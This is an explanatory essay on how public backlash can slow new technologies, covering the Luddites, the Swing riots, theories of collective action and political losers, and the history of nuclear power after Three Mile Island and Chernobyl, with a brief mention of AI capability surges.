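# Societal backlash as a brake on rapid technological change

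## What turns resistance into a brake on technology

New technologies regularly meet resistance from people whose income, safety or way of life they threaten. Backlash is the organized part of that resistance, the political, legal, labor or consumer action that a technology's spread or effects provoke. Most backlash changes little, but sometimes it makes a technology so costly or so slow to approve that growth falls off. That slowdown is an endogenous brake because the reaction comes from the technology's own growth, not from an outside shock such as a war or a recession.

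The best-known modern case is nuclear power, which several rich countries stopped expanding after years of protest, lawsuits and rising costs. Essays published in 2022 applied the idea of backlash as a brake to AI. It is unclear whether backlash could form fast enough to slow a capability surge, a period of months or a few years in which AI systems improve much faster than before, and forecasts often skip that question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examined two scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems, and found that both contain feedback that increases the danger and none that limits it. That criticism is fair, but adding protesters to a scenario does little to settle whether AI would slow down, since many protests have failed.

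### From grievance to delay

The loop starts when a technology spreads far enough to do visible harm, or to take work, money or standing from some group. The people who lose have to notice, blame the technology when they might as easily blame an employer, a bad harvest or the government, and then organize. A trigger event, such as an accident, scandal or visible harm, often speeds this up by turning scattered worry into organized opposition. The formation time is the time from first commercial use to the first organized opposition.

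Even organized opponents can't slow a technology until they reach a veto point, a body that can stop or delay a project, such as a court, a licensing agency, a town council or a supermarket chain. They have the most leverage where that body controls a chokepoint, an input or route to market that the technology cannot easily do without. If the body acts, perhaps by imposing a moratorium (a temporary ban on new approvals or construction), the technology costs more or arrives later, and fewer people adopt it. The binding time is the time from first commercial use to the first restriction that actually limits the technology. It can be decades longer than the formation time.

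There may be a regulatory ratchet, in which rules tighten after each incident and seldom loosen, even though slower spread should in principle mean fewer new harms, less pressure and looser rules. But as a technology spreads, it gains users who depend on it and will defend it politically, so a restriction that would have passed easily in the second year may be hopeless by the tenth.

### Four outcomes, and slowdowns with other causes

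The mildest effect resistance can have is delay. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1992) gives an extreme example. The gig mill, a machine for finishing woolen cloth, appeared in England in the early sixteenth century and angered the workers whose trade it threatened. A 1551 law banned it. The authorities enforced the ban until the late eighteenth century, and Parliament repealed the law only in 1809.

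Redirection means the technology goes ahead in a different form. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, points out that opponents often want to replace the old method with a different technique from the one the market would pick, and they use politics to get it. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, makes this choice part of a general framework, in which the ways a society can divide its resources depend on both which technologies it picks and how it shares the proceeds of each.

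Restricted activity can move to another place, firm or method, and this displacement offsets the restriction. Well-organized cloth workers in the west of England resisted machinery with some success, and Mokyr notes that the industry there lost out and declined. Barthélemy Thimonnier developed a sewing machine in France but met the same kind of hostility from artisans as earlier French inventors, and the sewing machine industry grew up in America.

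The last outcome is a halt, as when Germany closed its remaining nuclear reactors in 2023. How a case is classified depends a good deal on the geographic area considered. A halt in one county may count as displacement at the national level and have no effect globally.

Many slowdowns involve no backlash. Technical limits and weak demand both slowed the adoption of the threshing machine, which separates grain from chaff. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), Andrew Meikle invented it in 1786, but few farmers bought one before about 1810 because early models were expensive and unreliable. Even later, demand was weaker on heavy clay soils, where farmers grew less wheat, the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Scientists can also choose to pause in advance, as molecular biologists did in 1974 when they held off certain gene-splicing experiments.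 They were responding to dangers that nobody had yet seen, not to the technology's spread or to harm it had caused.

Showing that resistance slowed a technology therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without the resistance. Comparing places can mislead because protest tends to break out where a technology is spreading fastest. Places with more protest may therefore also have more of the technology, which makes resistance look ineffective even when it slows adoption. Comparing sales before and after a riot can also mislead, because sales may already have been falling. And firms that expect trouble may never invest, so resistance can slow a technology without leaving any event to study. Mokyr concedes that the effects of resistance "do not lend themselves readily to measurement and testing", but he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them for that reason.

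### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

On March 11, 1811, armed workers attacked a stocking factory at Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed a new kind of knitting frame that made wide cloth for cheap seamed stockings. They claimed to follow a "General Ludd", who did not exist. Over the next months, similar attacks spread to the woolen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester, according to an EBSCO account.

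The Luddites objected to employers who used machines to replace skilled workers and drive down wages, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. They were not simply afraid of machines. The cloth trade had lived with large innovations since the watermill in the thirteenth century, as History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* points out, and the attackers liked to use legal-sounding language because they believed they had custom, perhaps even law, on their side. They also petitioned, protested publicly and wrote to officials and industrialists.

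The Luddites had nearly every part of the loop: a spreading technology, a visible loss, a grievance and a good deal of organization. They lacked a veto point. Parliament might have helped, but it had legalized the gig mill two years before the attack at Arnold. Luddites near Halifax destroyed a gig mill in September 1812. The government sent some thirteen thousand troops, by EBSCO's figure, and the Frame Breaking Act of 1812 made destroying machinery punishable by death. History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* gives transportation to a penal colony as the penalty from 1721 until then, though The Victorian Web dates the death penalty to 1721. In January 1813 a special court at York sent 17 men to be hanged.

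The main wave of attacks had ended by December 1812, though isolated attacks went on until about 1816. EBSCO's account attributes the decline partly to suppression and partly to better economic conditions. Some employers may well have put off buying frames for a season or longer, but the textile trades continued to mechanize. Mokyr argues that Britain had an advantage in the Industrial Revolution because its government consistently sided with innovators, even though resistance was common.

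### The Swing riots of 1830

The next great wave of machine-breaking came from farm workers. Rural laborers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing with a flail. Meikle's threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold with horse power and tenfold with water power, and after 1810 it became cheap and reliable enough to spread. Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, with arson, looting, attacks on the authorities, and threatening letters in the name of a mythical Captain Swing. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Army units put down the rising, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but according to The Peel Web only nine men were hanged, while nearly 500 were transported.

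Historians have blamed the riots on causes including a poor harvest, the strained system of poor relief, Irish immigration, and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms. Some doubt that machines mattered much. Caprettini and Voth tried to measure how much machines contributed. To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from January 1800 to July 1830, for "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines mentioned in government farm surveys and compared the locations with riot records for 9,674 parishes.

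The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no known machine and 26.1 percent in those with at least one. After controlling for factors including population density, the share of farm workers and the distance to the first riot, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This could still be coincidence, or farmers might have avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. So Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument, meaning a factor that should affect riots only through the number of machines in a parish. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay. Soil type had no significant relation to unrest before 1830 but a strong one afterwards. Using this method, they estimated that each additional machine attributable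 to soil type led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

That number is about 17 times the simple estimate, so it is hard to take literally. Much of the gap probably comes from machines that were never advertised in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but threshers had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the search missed machines at that rate everywhere, each machine in use would have led to about 0.7 riots, a very rough estimate but still a large effect. Wheat districts may also have differed from clay districts in unrecorded ways, though the two looked alike in poor relief, occupations and population density. The direction of the result seems solid, but its exact size is uncertain.

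The study also helps explain why losing work to machines provokes unrest in some places more than in others. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, where a displaced thresher could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where enclosure had already taken the commons on which laborers kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

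### Whether the riots slowed the threshing machine

All this shows that machines caused riots. There is much less evidence that the riots then slowed the spread of machines, which they must have done to count as a brake. Mokyr states that the Swing rioters did slow the spread of threshing machines, whereas the handloom weavers who rioted in the 1820s failed to slow the power loom, but he gives no figures.

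*Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), a policy brief on the same research, offers better support. It reports that after the unrest, farmers in the affected areas avoided installing new machines, not only threshing machines. Invention suffered too. After 1830, patenting rates were higher farther from the riots, a pattern absent from the earlier data. But the brief does not give the size or duration of the fall in adoption, and the 2020 journal article contains no estimate of later adoption.

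Even a good local estimate would leave the national effect uncertain. Comparing parishes that rioted with those that did not would exaggerate the slowdown if farmers in the quiet parishes bought the machines that farmers in the riotous ones did not. It would miss most of the slowdown if the riots frightened farmers everywhere out of buying machines. The riots probably delayed adoption in the districts where they happened, but the length of the delay is unknown.

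Farm laborers managed this even though the Luddites, who were more skilled and practiced, did not. Arson raised the expected cost of owning a thresher, and each farmer then decided for himself, without a ban from any court or council. The rioters could in effect block the machine farm by farm, at thousands of farms, many of which had barns vulnerable to arson. They may also have faced milder opposition locally. The Peel Web describes the local gentry as often sympathetic, although the special commissions were savage.

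### Why a few losers can defeat many winners

Why should anyone fight a technology through Parliament or with a torch, and not simply decline to buy it? Mokyr's answer is that markets have no way to register a "no". A person who likes a new product can vote for it with money. A person who dislikes it can stay away, but has no say over what everybody else buys, even when their purchases cost him his job. Losers therefore try to move the decision somewhere else. Mokyr writes the way a society decides on new techniques as a weighted mixture:

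G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G_M is the verdict of the market, G_D is that of a designated group (a parliament, an expert panel, a court, a dictator or even a violent mob), and G_V is that of a popular vote. Each weight can be read as the share of cases decided in that way. If α, the weight on G_M, is 1, the market decides every case. Opponents of a technology want α to be smaller, and much of the politics of technology is a struggle over these weights, often before anyone argues about a particular machine.

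Some people who lose from a new technology resist it harder than others. In Mokyr's account, owners of old equipment seldom resist hard because they can buy the new equipment. Lancashire mill owners who had used water power, for example, put their money into steam. A skilled worker of fifty, however, cannot sell his skill and buy another. Craft guilds protected their members' investment in their skills by fixing prices and methods and by controlling who could enter the trade.

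People who want to resist a technology may still fail to organize, because resistance takes money and time while its benefits go to everyone in the group. The economist Mancur Olson's *collective action* (2008) compares groups of different sizes. If ten identical firms share an interest, each receives a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group. If a million people share it, each receives a millionth, so it makes sense for each to leave the work to others. Small groups can therefore organize where large ones cannot, unless the large group has what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has done his part.

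Suppose a new process would save a million customers $10 a year each and cost five established firms $1 million a year each, for a net gain to society of $5 million a year. A licensing agency has to approve the process, and a campaign to make it refuse would cost $400,000. Any one of the firms would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign, and if all five shared the bill, each would pay $80,000. The customers could match that spending for 40 cents each. But a customer who gives 40 cents improves the odds of approval by perhaps one in a million, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to him, and he gets his $10 anyway if the others pay. So no customer gives, the agency hears only from the firms, and the process stays off the market.

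The customers could also pay the firms to stop resisting. If each customer paid $6, together they would more than cover the firms' loss, and each would still keep $4. Mokyr observes that this rarely happens because it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they lost, and because collecting the $6 runs into the same problem as collecting the 40 cents.

The result depends on who stands to gain. If one company owns the new process and expects to earn $3 million a year from it, the agency will hear from a second well-funded party. The handloom weavers were in roughly the opposite position to the firms. They lost heavily but were more scattered than the people who gained from the power loom.

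Poor laborers revolted in some 3,000 incidents in 1830, although Olson's logic, taken strictly, implies that they should hardly ever revolt. Part of the explanation is that neighbors in small villages can shame each other, which is a kind of selective incentive that Olson allows for. The Luddites' incentive was harsher, since a proclamation in Ned Ludd's name, dated December 23, 1811, promised death to anyone who informed on the frame-breakers.

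### Rulers who fear for their power

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the groups that block new technology are those afraid of losing political power, rather than those that would only lose income. It notes that economic losers have blocked major change fairly rarely, and that the Luddites and many groups like them failed. It also argues that a group strong enough to block a technology should be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds, which would usually make the group richer. The group may still block the technology if it could lose its power as a result, because nobody can credibly promise to keep compensating people who no longer have any power.

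In their model a monopolist who also governs has to decide whether to block a rival's better technique. He keeps power with probability q if he blocks and with the lower probability s if he does not. Let T be what holding power is worth to him, Π his profit from the old technique, R the tax he could collect on the new one, and C the cost of blocking. He blocks if

(q − s)T + Π − sR > C

In an example with T = 100, Π = 10, R = 20 and C = 5, the left side is −10 if his position is safe either way (q = s = 1), so he lets the technique in and taxes it. If he has a 90 percent chance of survival when he blocks the technique but only 70 percent when he admits it, the left side is 16, and he blocks it. His profits are the same in both cases, so his decision changes only because the technique now threatens his power.

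Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, against 1,357 km in the Habsburg empire and 501 km in Russia. They argue that landowners in all four stood to lose economically from industry, but those in Britain and Germany expected to stay in power, while the Russian and Austrian elites feared that railways would bring revolution. The explanation is speculative, as they acknowledge. Russia was also far poorer, so some of the gap may reflect weak demand or a lack of capital, and track lengths alone cannot separate the causes. Tokugawa Japan, which they do not discuss, is a clearer case of the motive. By Mokyr's account, its government eliminated muskets to keep its monopoly on violence.

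*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006), a later version of the theory, adds that rulers block new technology when they have some hold on power but good reason to think they might lose it. Rulers on either side of this in-between group adopt it. Those who face strong competition would probably lose office if they didn't, and those with nothing to fear can do so safely. A strong rival abroad makes rulers less likely to block technology, because a country that falls behind technologically invites invasion. Russia's rulers, for example, dropped their opposition to industry after they lost the Crimean War.

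## Nuclear power, from the 1950s to the present

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to make heat, then uses the heat to make steam that drives a turbine. In the United States, the last order of the century came 21 years after the first commercial plant. The dates don't fit very well with the common conclusion that protest and the country's worst reactor accident killed the industry. People draw that conclusion because opponents fought the industry for most of those 21 years and the accident came right at the end.

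### Optimism and the first siting fights

In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced "Atoms for Peace", a program to turn nuclear weapons technology to civilian use. A year later Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". His agency both promoted and licensed reactors. The first commercial American plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. *Three Strikes and Out?* (Ebinger 2016) dates the big push for nuclear power to 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale plant from General Electric. Utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

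Opposition to nuclear power began only about five years after nuclear power itself. In the early 1960s, residents of Bodega Bay, a fishing town north of San Francisco, fought a reactor planned for a site close to the San Andreas Fault, and the utility abandoned the plan in 1964. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces national groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists back to local fights like this one.

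The economist Andrew Benson (2019) explains in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* why such towns could organize. Olson's logic favors small groups, and near a reactor the small group is the people who would have to flee an accident, while the benefit, electricity, is spread over households hundreds of miles away. The neighbors also already have a town council or a state legislature whose members want their votes, so they don't need to build an organization from nothing. The promised jobs may not win them over, either. Some people in Bodega Bay saw growth as a drawback because it would spoil a small town.

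### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

A law that took effect in January 1970 required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of what they approved. The Atomic Energy Commission applied it narrowly, letting its licensing boards ignore matters such as the hot water a plant discharges unless somebody raised them at a hearing. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had to weigh environmental effects itself for every plant, including those already under construction.

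The ruling was the first restriction to apply to the whole American nuclear industry, 14 years after Shippingport. The Commission had to rewrite its procedures and re-examine plants it had considered settled. It issued 10 construction permits in 1970, 4 in 1971 and 8 in 1972, though the ruling can explain only the later part of that dip. By 1974 it was issuing 23 a year.

Utilities kept ordering reactors despite the ruling, with 38 orders in 1972 and 42 in 1973, the industry's two best years. In the longer run, though, the ruling gave opponents more to argue about, and they became more skilled at making their case. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the activists who fought the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire became experts in reactor faults and regulatory law because they could not credibly oppose a plant otherwise.

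### Orders collapsed before the accident

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Reactors licensed to run at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
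| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 87 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 96 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 101 |

The Energy Information Administration counts 259 reactors ordered in the United States between 1953 and 2003, 246 of them by the end of 1974. It counts the other 13 orders, along with 37 cancellations, from 1975 through 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, so it cannot have caused this drop in orders or these cancellations.

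The most obvious cause is weak demand for power. Until 1973 American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, so a utility that ordered a reactor that year expected to need twice as much power by the early 1980s. Total generation, calculated from nuclear output and its share of the total, grew only about 25 percent between 1973 and 1983, or a little over 2 percent a year, and most of the plants were not needed. Utilities also dropped or postponed coal plants in those years, even though coal had no comparable protest movement.

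Borrowing also became more expensive. Most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity, so the owner pays interest on a growing debt until the plant opens. If a utility has spent $1 billion on an unfinished plant, a year's delay costs it $50 million at 5 percent interest and $150 million at the roughly 15 percent that utilities faced in the early 1980s. This makes the effects of backlash and high interest rates hard to separate, since a lawsuit that delays a plant costs the utility more when rates are high.

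The industry also managed its projects badly. Four companies supplied reactors, and about twenty engineering firms customized them for different utilities, so builders repeatedly worked on designs they had not built before. The worst example is the Washington Public Power Supply System, which tried to build five reactors on three sites with three designs and defaulted on its bonds. The plants that did open were unreliable. The average American reactor produced only 54 percent of its potential output in 1973 and 56 percent as late as 1984, compared with 88 percent in 2003. Even without protests, a utility deciding on a new plant in 1976 had good commercial reasons not to build it.

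Hultman and Koomey (2013) make roughly this case, pointing out that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island, and that the industry already had serious economic problems. This seems right as an account of the fall in orders. It is less convincing about the plants that utilities had already started to build, where the rules matter much more.

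### The regulatory ratchet

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged about 1,600 cables. It disabled the emergency cooling system of one reactor because the cables for the main systems and their backups ran close together. Operators found another way to cool the reactor, and no radiation escaped.

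The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing that January, issued fire guidelines in 1976 and a binding rule in 1980. A plant can comply with the rule by keeping each set of safety cables at least 20 feet from its backup, with sprinklers and nothing flammable in between, or by separating them with a barrier that can hold back a fire for three hours. The rule also allows a few other arrangements. It is hard to object to as safety engineering, since the fire had exposed a real flaw.

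Requiring 20 feet of separation adds little cost while a plant is still being designed, but in a half-built plant, workers have to pull out cable they have already installed. Benson's later paper, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), cites an engineering firm's description of this as a triple penalty, because the utility pays for the first installation, its removal and the second installation. Suppose the cable cost $10 million to install and $5 million to remove. The utility would pay $25 million instead of $10 million. If the change also delayed a plant with $1 billion already invested in it by six months, interest at 10 percent would add another $50 million, twice the cost of the cable work.

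The fire rule was one of many, and its share of the rise in construction times and costs is hard to isolate. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts, which attributes much of the increase to rules that changed during construction. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, an extreme case, opened in 2016, 43 years after work began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

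Nuclear regulations accumulate because the regulator gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so hardly anyone has a reason to remove a rule. AI Impacts leaves open whether activists deliberately pursued higher costs as a strategy or the regulator had no incentive to care about building plants. The rules accumulated even though the antinuclear movement never won a national vote against nuclear power.

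### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve failed to close at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. People living nearby received an average radiation dose of 1.7 millirem, less than they would get from natural sources in two days. The regulator's report that year found no injuries among workers or neighbors.

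The reaction was far greater than those doses warranted. The Commission granted no full-power operating licenses in 1979 and has regarded the accident as a turning point ever since. A panel President Carter appointed to investigate the accident wanted to abolish the Commission in its existing form.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, tried to explain such reactions. He had asked different groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Experts put nuclear power 20th, roughly in line with the deaths it caused, while college students and members of the League of Women Voters put it first. Slovic thought the public was also judging other qualities of the risk, which he grouped into two clusters. The first, which he called dread, covers a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair split between those who benefit and those who bear the danger. The second covers risks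 that are new, invisible or slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both.

A reactor accident that kills nobody can still alarm the public, because it can signal that the people in charge do not understand the reactor and that the next accident could be far worse. A train crash can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond those involved, because trains are familiar and the crash does not change what people expect of the next one. Slovic concluded that it may be worth spending more to prevent accidents that send such a signal than their direct harm would justify. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) included this idea in a wider framework for how psychology, institutions and culture can magnify the effects of an event that experts rate as minor.

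The account is persuasive, but it leaves out timing. In October 1966, part of the fuel melted in Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. This was a very strong signal of danger, yet the next year utilities ordered 29 reactors, the most up to that point. Fermi 1 was a small experimental plant and released very little radiation, but there was also no national antinuclear movement to explain to people what the accident meant. By 1979 there was one, with its own lawyers and engineers.

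### How much did the accident change?

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, but the accident could still lead them to cancel plants under construction. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, count 94 reactors at some stage of construction at the time. Utilities finished 52 of them and cancelled 42. Before the accident they had cancelled only 3 reactors on which building had begun, and between 1980 and 1984 they cancelled 32. Cancelling a plant after spending a billion dollars on it is a much more serious decision than cancelling one before construction starts. These figures are therefore a good answer to Hultman and Koomey, whose 40 percent consists mostly of plants that utilities had not begun to build.

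Poberejsky and Gex estimate how many reactors the United States would have had without the Three Mile Island accident. They build a "synthetic" United States, an average of other countries, weighted to match the American reactor count as closely as possible before 1979. By 2020 the synthetic country has 284 reactors and the real one has 96, a gap of 188 that they attribute to the accident.

That estimate is far too high. The comparison excludes Belgium, Spain and Sweden because they also cut back, and includes countries such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union because they kept building. Choosing comparison countries by how many reactors they later built almost guarantees a large gap. The match before 1979 is also loose, with 49 synthetic reactors in 1970 against 78 real ones. The method also cannot account for the fact that American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975.

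They also argue that the accident froze innovation, since patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell from about 250 a year worldwide to around 30 in 1980. But that patent class mainly covers devices such as nuclear batteries. Reactors and power plants have their own patent classes, neither of which fell in that way. Government research funding did fall, from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about half a billion by the late 1990s, in 2022 prices. Much of the early drop was in funding for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn and had other opponents, including people worried about the spread of nuclear weapons.

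The accident and the rules that followed it probably account for some of the 42 reactors abandoned in the United States. High interest rates and weak demand, which were at their worst in the same few years, would have ended many of the projects anyway.

### Chernobyl, democracies and the fossil-fuel lobby

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned in the open air, spreading fallout over much of Europe for about nine days. The authorities took 36 hours to tell local residents. In Finland the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy dropped from 35 to 22 percent.

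U.S. utilities continued building nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, although Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) claims that the accident ended construction. The last order dated from 1978 and the last construction permits from 1979, but as utilities finished old projects, the number of licensed reactors rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compare yearly growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. They classify 15 of the countries as democracies, based on their political institutions in 1985. After adjusting for national income, growth fell by about 1.2 reactors per country per year in the democracies and by 0.3 in the others. An earlier abstract by Qian (2023), *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear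 Energy Investment*, attributed the reduction to longer construction delays in democracies. The newest version, an abstract in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), adds data from the Soviet Union and China and finds that democracies also had more news coverage of the disaster.

The number of reactors that open each year is a poor measure of Chernobyl's effect, because a reactor takes about seven years to build on average, and openings in 1988 mostly depended on what utilities ordered in the 1970s. Growth would have slowed in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl, because the United States, which had more reactors than any other democracy, had few ordered plants left to finish. The price of oil also roughly halved in 1986, which made the alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. Measuring construction delays could avoid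 the problem, since an accident can hold up a plant already on order, but the evidence on delays is mixed. Benson's 2022 paper finds that the accidents lengthened construction, whereas an earlier study that it reviews found no significant effect from either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

The division between democracies and non-democracies is also imprecise. South Korea and Taiwan count as non-democracies because of their governments in 1985, but both democratized within about a decade, and South Korea in particular kept building reactors.

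The most original part of the study concerns who exploited the fear. Makarin and colleagues match donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies to votes in Congress. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for the nuclear industry. Afterwards they were less likely to do so, almost entirely on close votes. Donations from fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other companies in the 1986 election cycle, but that estimate barely passes a loose test of significance, and among companies that gave, the size of the gifts did not measurably change. The British evidence is clearer. After Chernobyl, Members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave an extra 0.13 anti-nuclear speeches a month, when the average for all members was 0.02. They did not start talking more about health or clean water, which suggests that they had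 not just become more worried about safety in general.

So rivals of a technology use its accidents, much as Olson would predict when a few firms have a lot at stake. In the American case, they were defending a halt that was already eight years old, and they may well have helped prolong it.

The same authors estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life, or 380 million in the 2025 version of their 2024 paper, because countries burned more coal and gas in place of the missing reactors. They warn against taking the earlier number literally, and the increase of about a fifth between drafts supports their caution. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* puts the shortfall at nearly 400 plants compared with earlier projections, but those projections assume that the boom would have continued. Some of the harm is still real, because slowing one technology usually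 means using more of another, in this case coal.

The effect of an accident on voters is easier to see in Sweden, where rain brought Chernobyl's fallout down on some districts and missed others more or less at random. The Green Party entered parliament in the 1988 election, and it did better in municipalities with more radioactive cesium on the ground, even after accounting for earlier local attitudes to nuclear power. Surveys suggest that opposition to nuclear energy also rose in those places. But the seats the Greens won did not give them the power to block nuclear energy, and Sweden was still getting over 40 percent of its electricity from reactors decades later.

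### Do local politics make plants more expensive?

If opponents get their leverage from town councils and state agencies, plants should cost more where those bodies have more power. Benson tested this prediction on 1,340 power plants worldwide and separately on American plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s.

Benson compared nuclear plants with coal plants in the same American states, because states also differ in wages and other things that affect building costs. Environmentalists of that period mostly left coal alone, and some preferred it to nuclear power. Nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build in states with greener politics, but coal plants did not. This rules out a general difference in building costs as the explanation, but not problems specific to reactors, such as the risk of earthquakes in California, which also has green voters.

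California shows how public opposition can slow a technology. Federal law reserves nuclear safety to the national regulator, so a state cannot reject a reactor for being dangerous. Opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant went to the State Lands Commission and the Public Utilities Commission instead. They drew huge crowds and won the support of Governor Jerry Brown, and the plant opened about ten years late. By 1978 the state had banned new reactors, except for four already under construction. To get around federal law, legislators presented the ban as an economic measure to protect against the unknown cost of storing used fuel. Benson doubts that the ban stopped many plants, since orders had dried up everywhere. But San Diego Gas & Electric lobbied hard for an exemption, so the ban probably stopped at least one.

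The worldwide results are weaker. In the 2022 paper, a country one standard deviation more decentralized than another took about 9.5 percent longer to build a reactor, or eight extra months for a typical large one. The link disappears when Benson compares only reactors of the same model. Eight months is also small compared with the increase in American construction time, which more than doubled. Local vetoes probably caused a modest part of the slowdown at most plants, though they caused the majority of it at a few.

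Governments can also pay people who could block a reactor to accept it. Japan used a national fund to pay the towns near its reactors, along with local fishermen and farmers. Mokyr thought winners and losers rarely manage to strike such a bargain, but reactors make it easier because governments can identify the losers by where they live.

### France, Germany, Italy and Austria

All four countries had protesters and, after 1973, the same expensive oil. They ended up in very different places.

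France announced a large nuclear program in 1974, named after the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, with no public or parliamentary debate. A single state-owned utility ordered the plants from a single supplier and built the same few designs repeatedly. Protests were large, but opponents had almost no institution to which they could take their objections. They won their best-known victory in 1981, when a new president canceled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany. France now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Growth in electricity demand also slowed in France, so slower growth alone doesn't stop a nuclear program if the government has decided to replace oil and can borrow cheaply.

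In Germany, opponents of nuclear power worked through protest, the courts and electoral politics. In 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in wine country near the French border. An administrative court halted the work, and the plant was never built. The movement that grew out of Wyhl helped to found the Green Party. No new reactor construction started in Germany after 1982. The Greens joined the national government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government relaxed in 2010.

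On March 11, 2011, an earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its backup power, and three reactors melted down. Within three days, Germany suspended the extension of its own plants' lives, and within three months it committed to closing them all by 2022, although no German reactor had failed. The last ones shut in April 2023. By one estimate that AI Impacts cites, closing half of the fleet added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

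Italians can force a national vote to repeal a law, and they did so in 1987, a year after Chernobyl. The three questions were technical, but the public treated them as a verdict on nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each. The country had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters voted against them in another referendum three months after Fukushima.

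Austria rejected nuclear power before any of the famous accidents, which shows that a narrow referendum majority can block a technology without a disaster to trigger it. The government had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf on the Danube and put its opening to a referendum in November 1978, expecting to win. It lost by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant never ran. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* lists Austria among the countries that cut back after Chernobyl, but by then the ban was more than seven years old.

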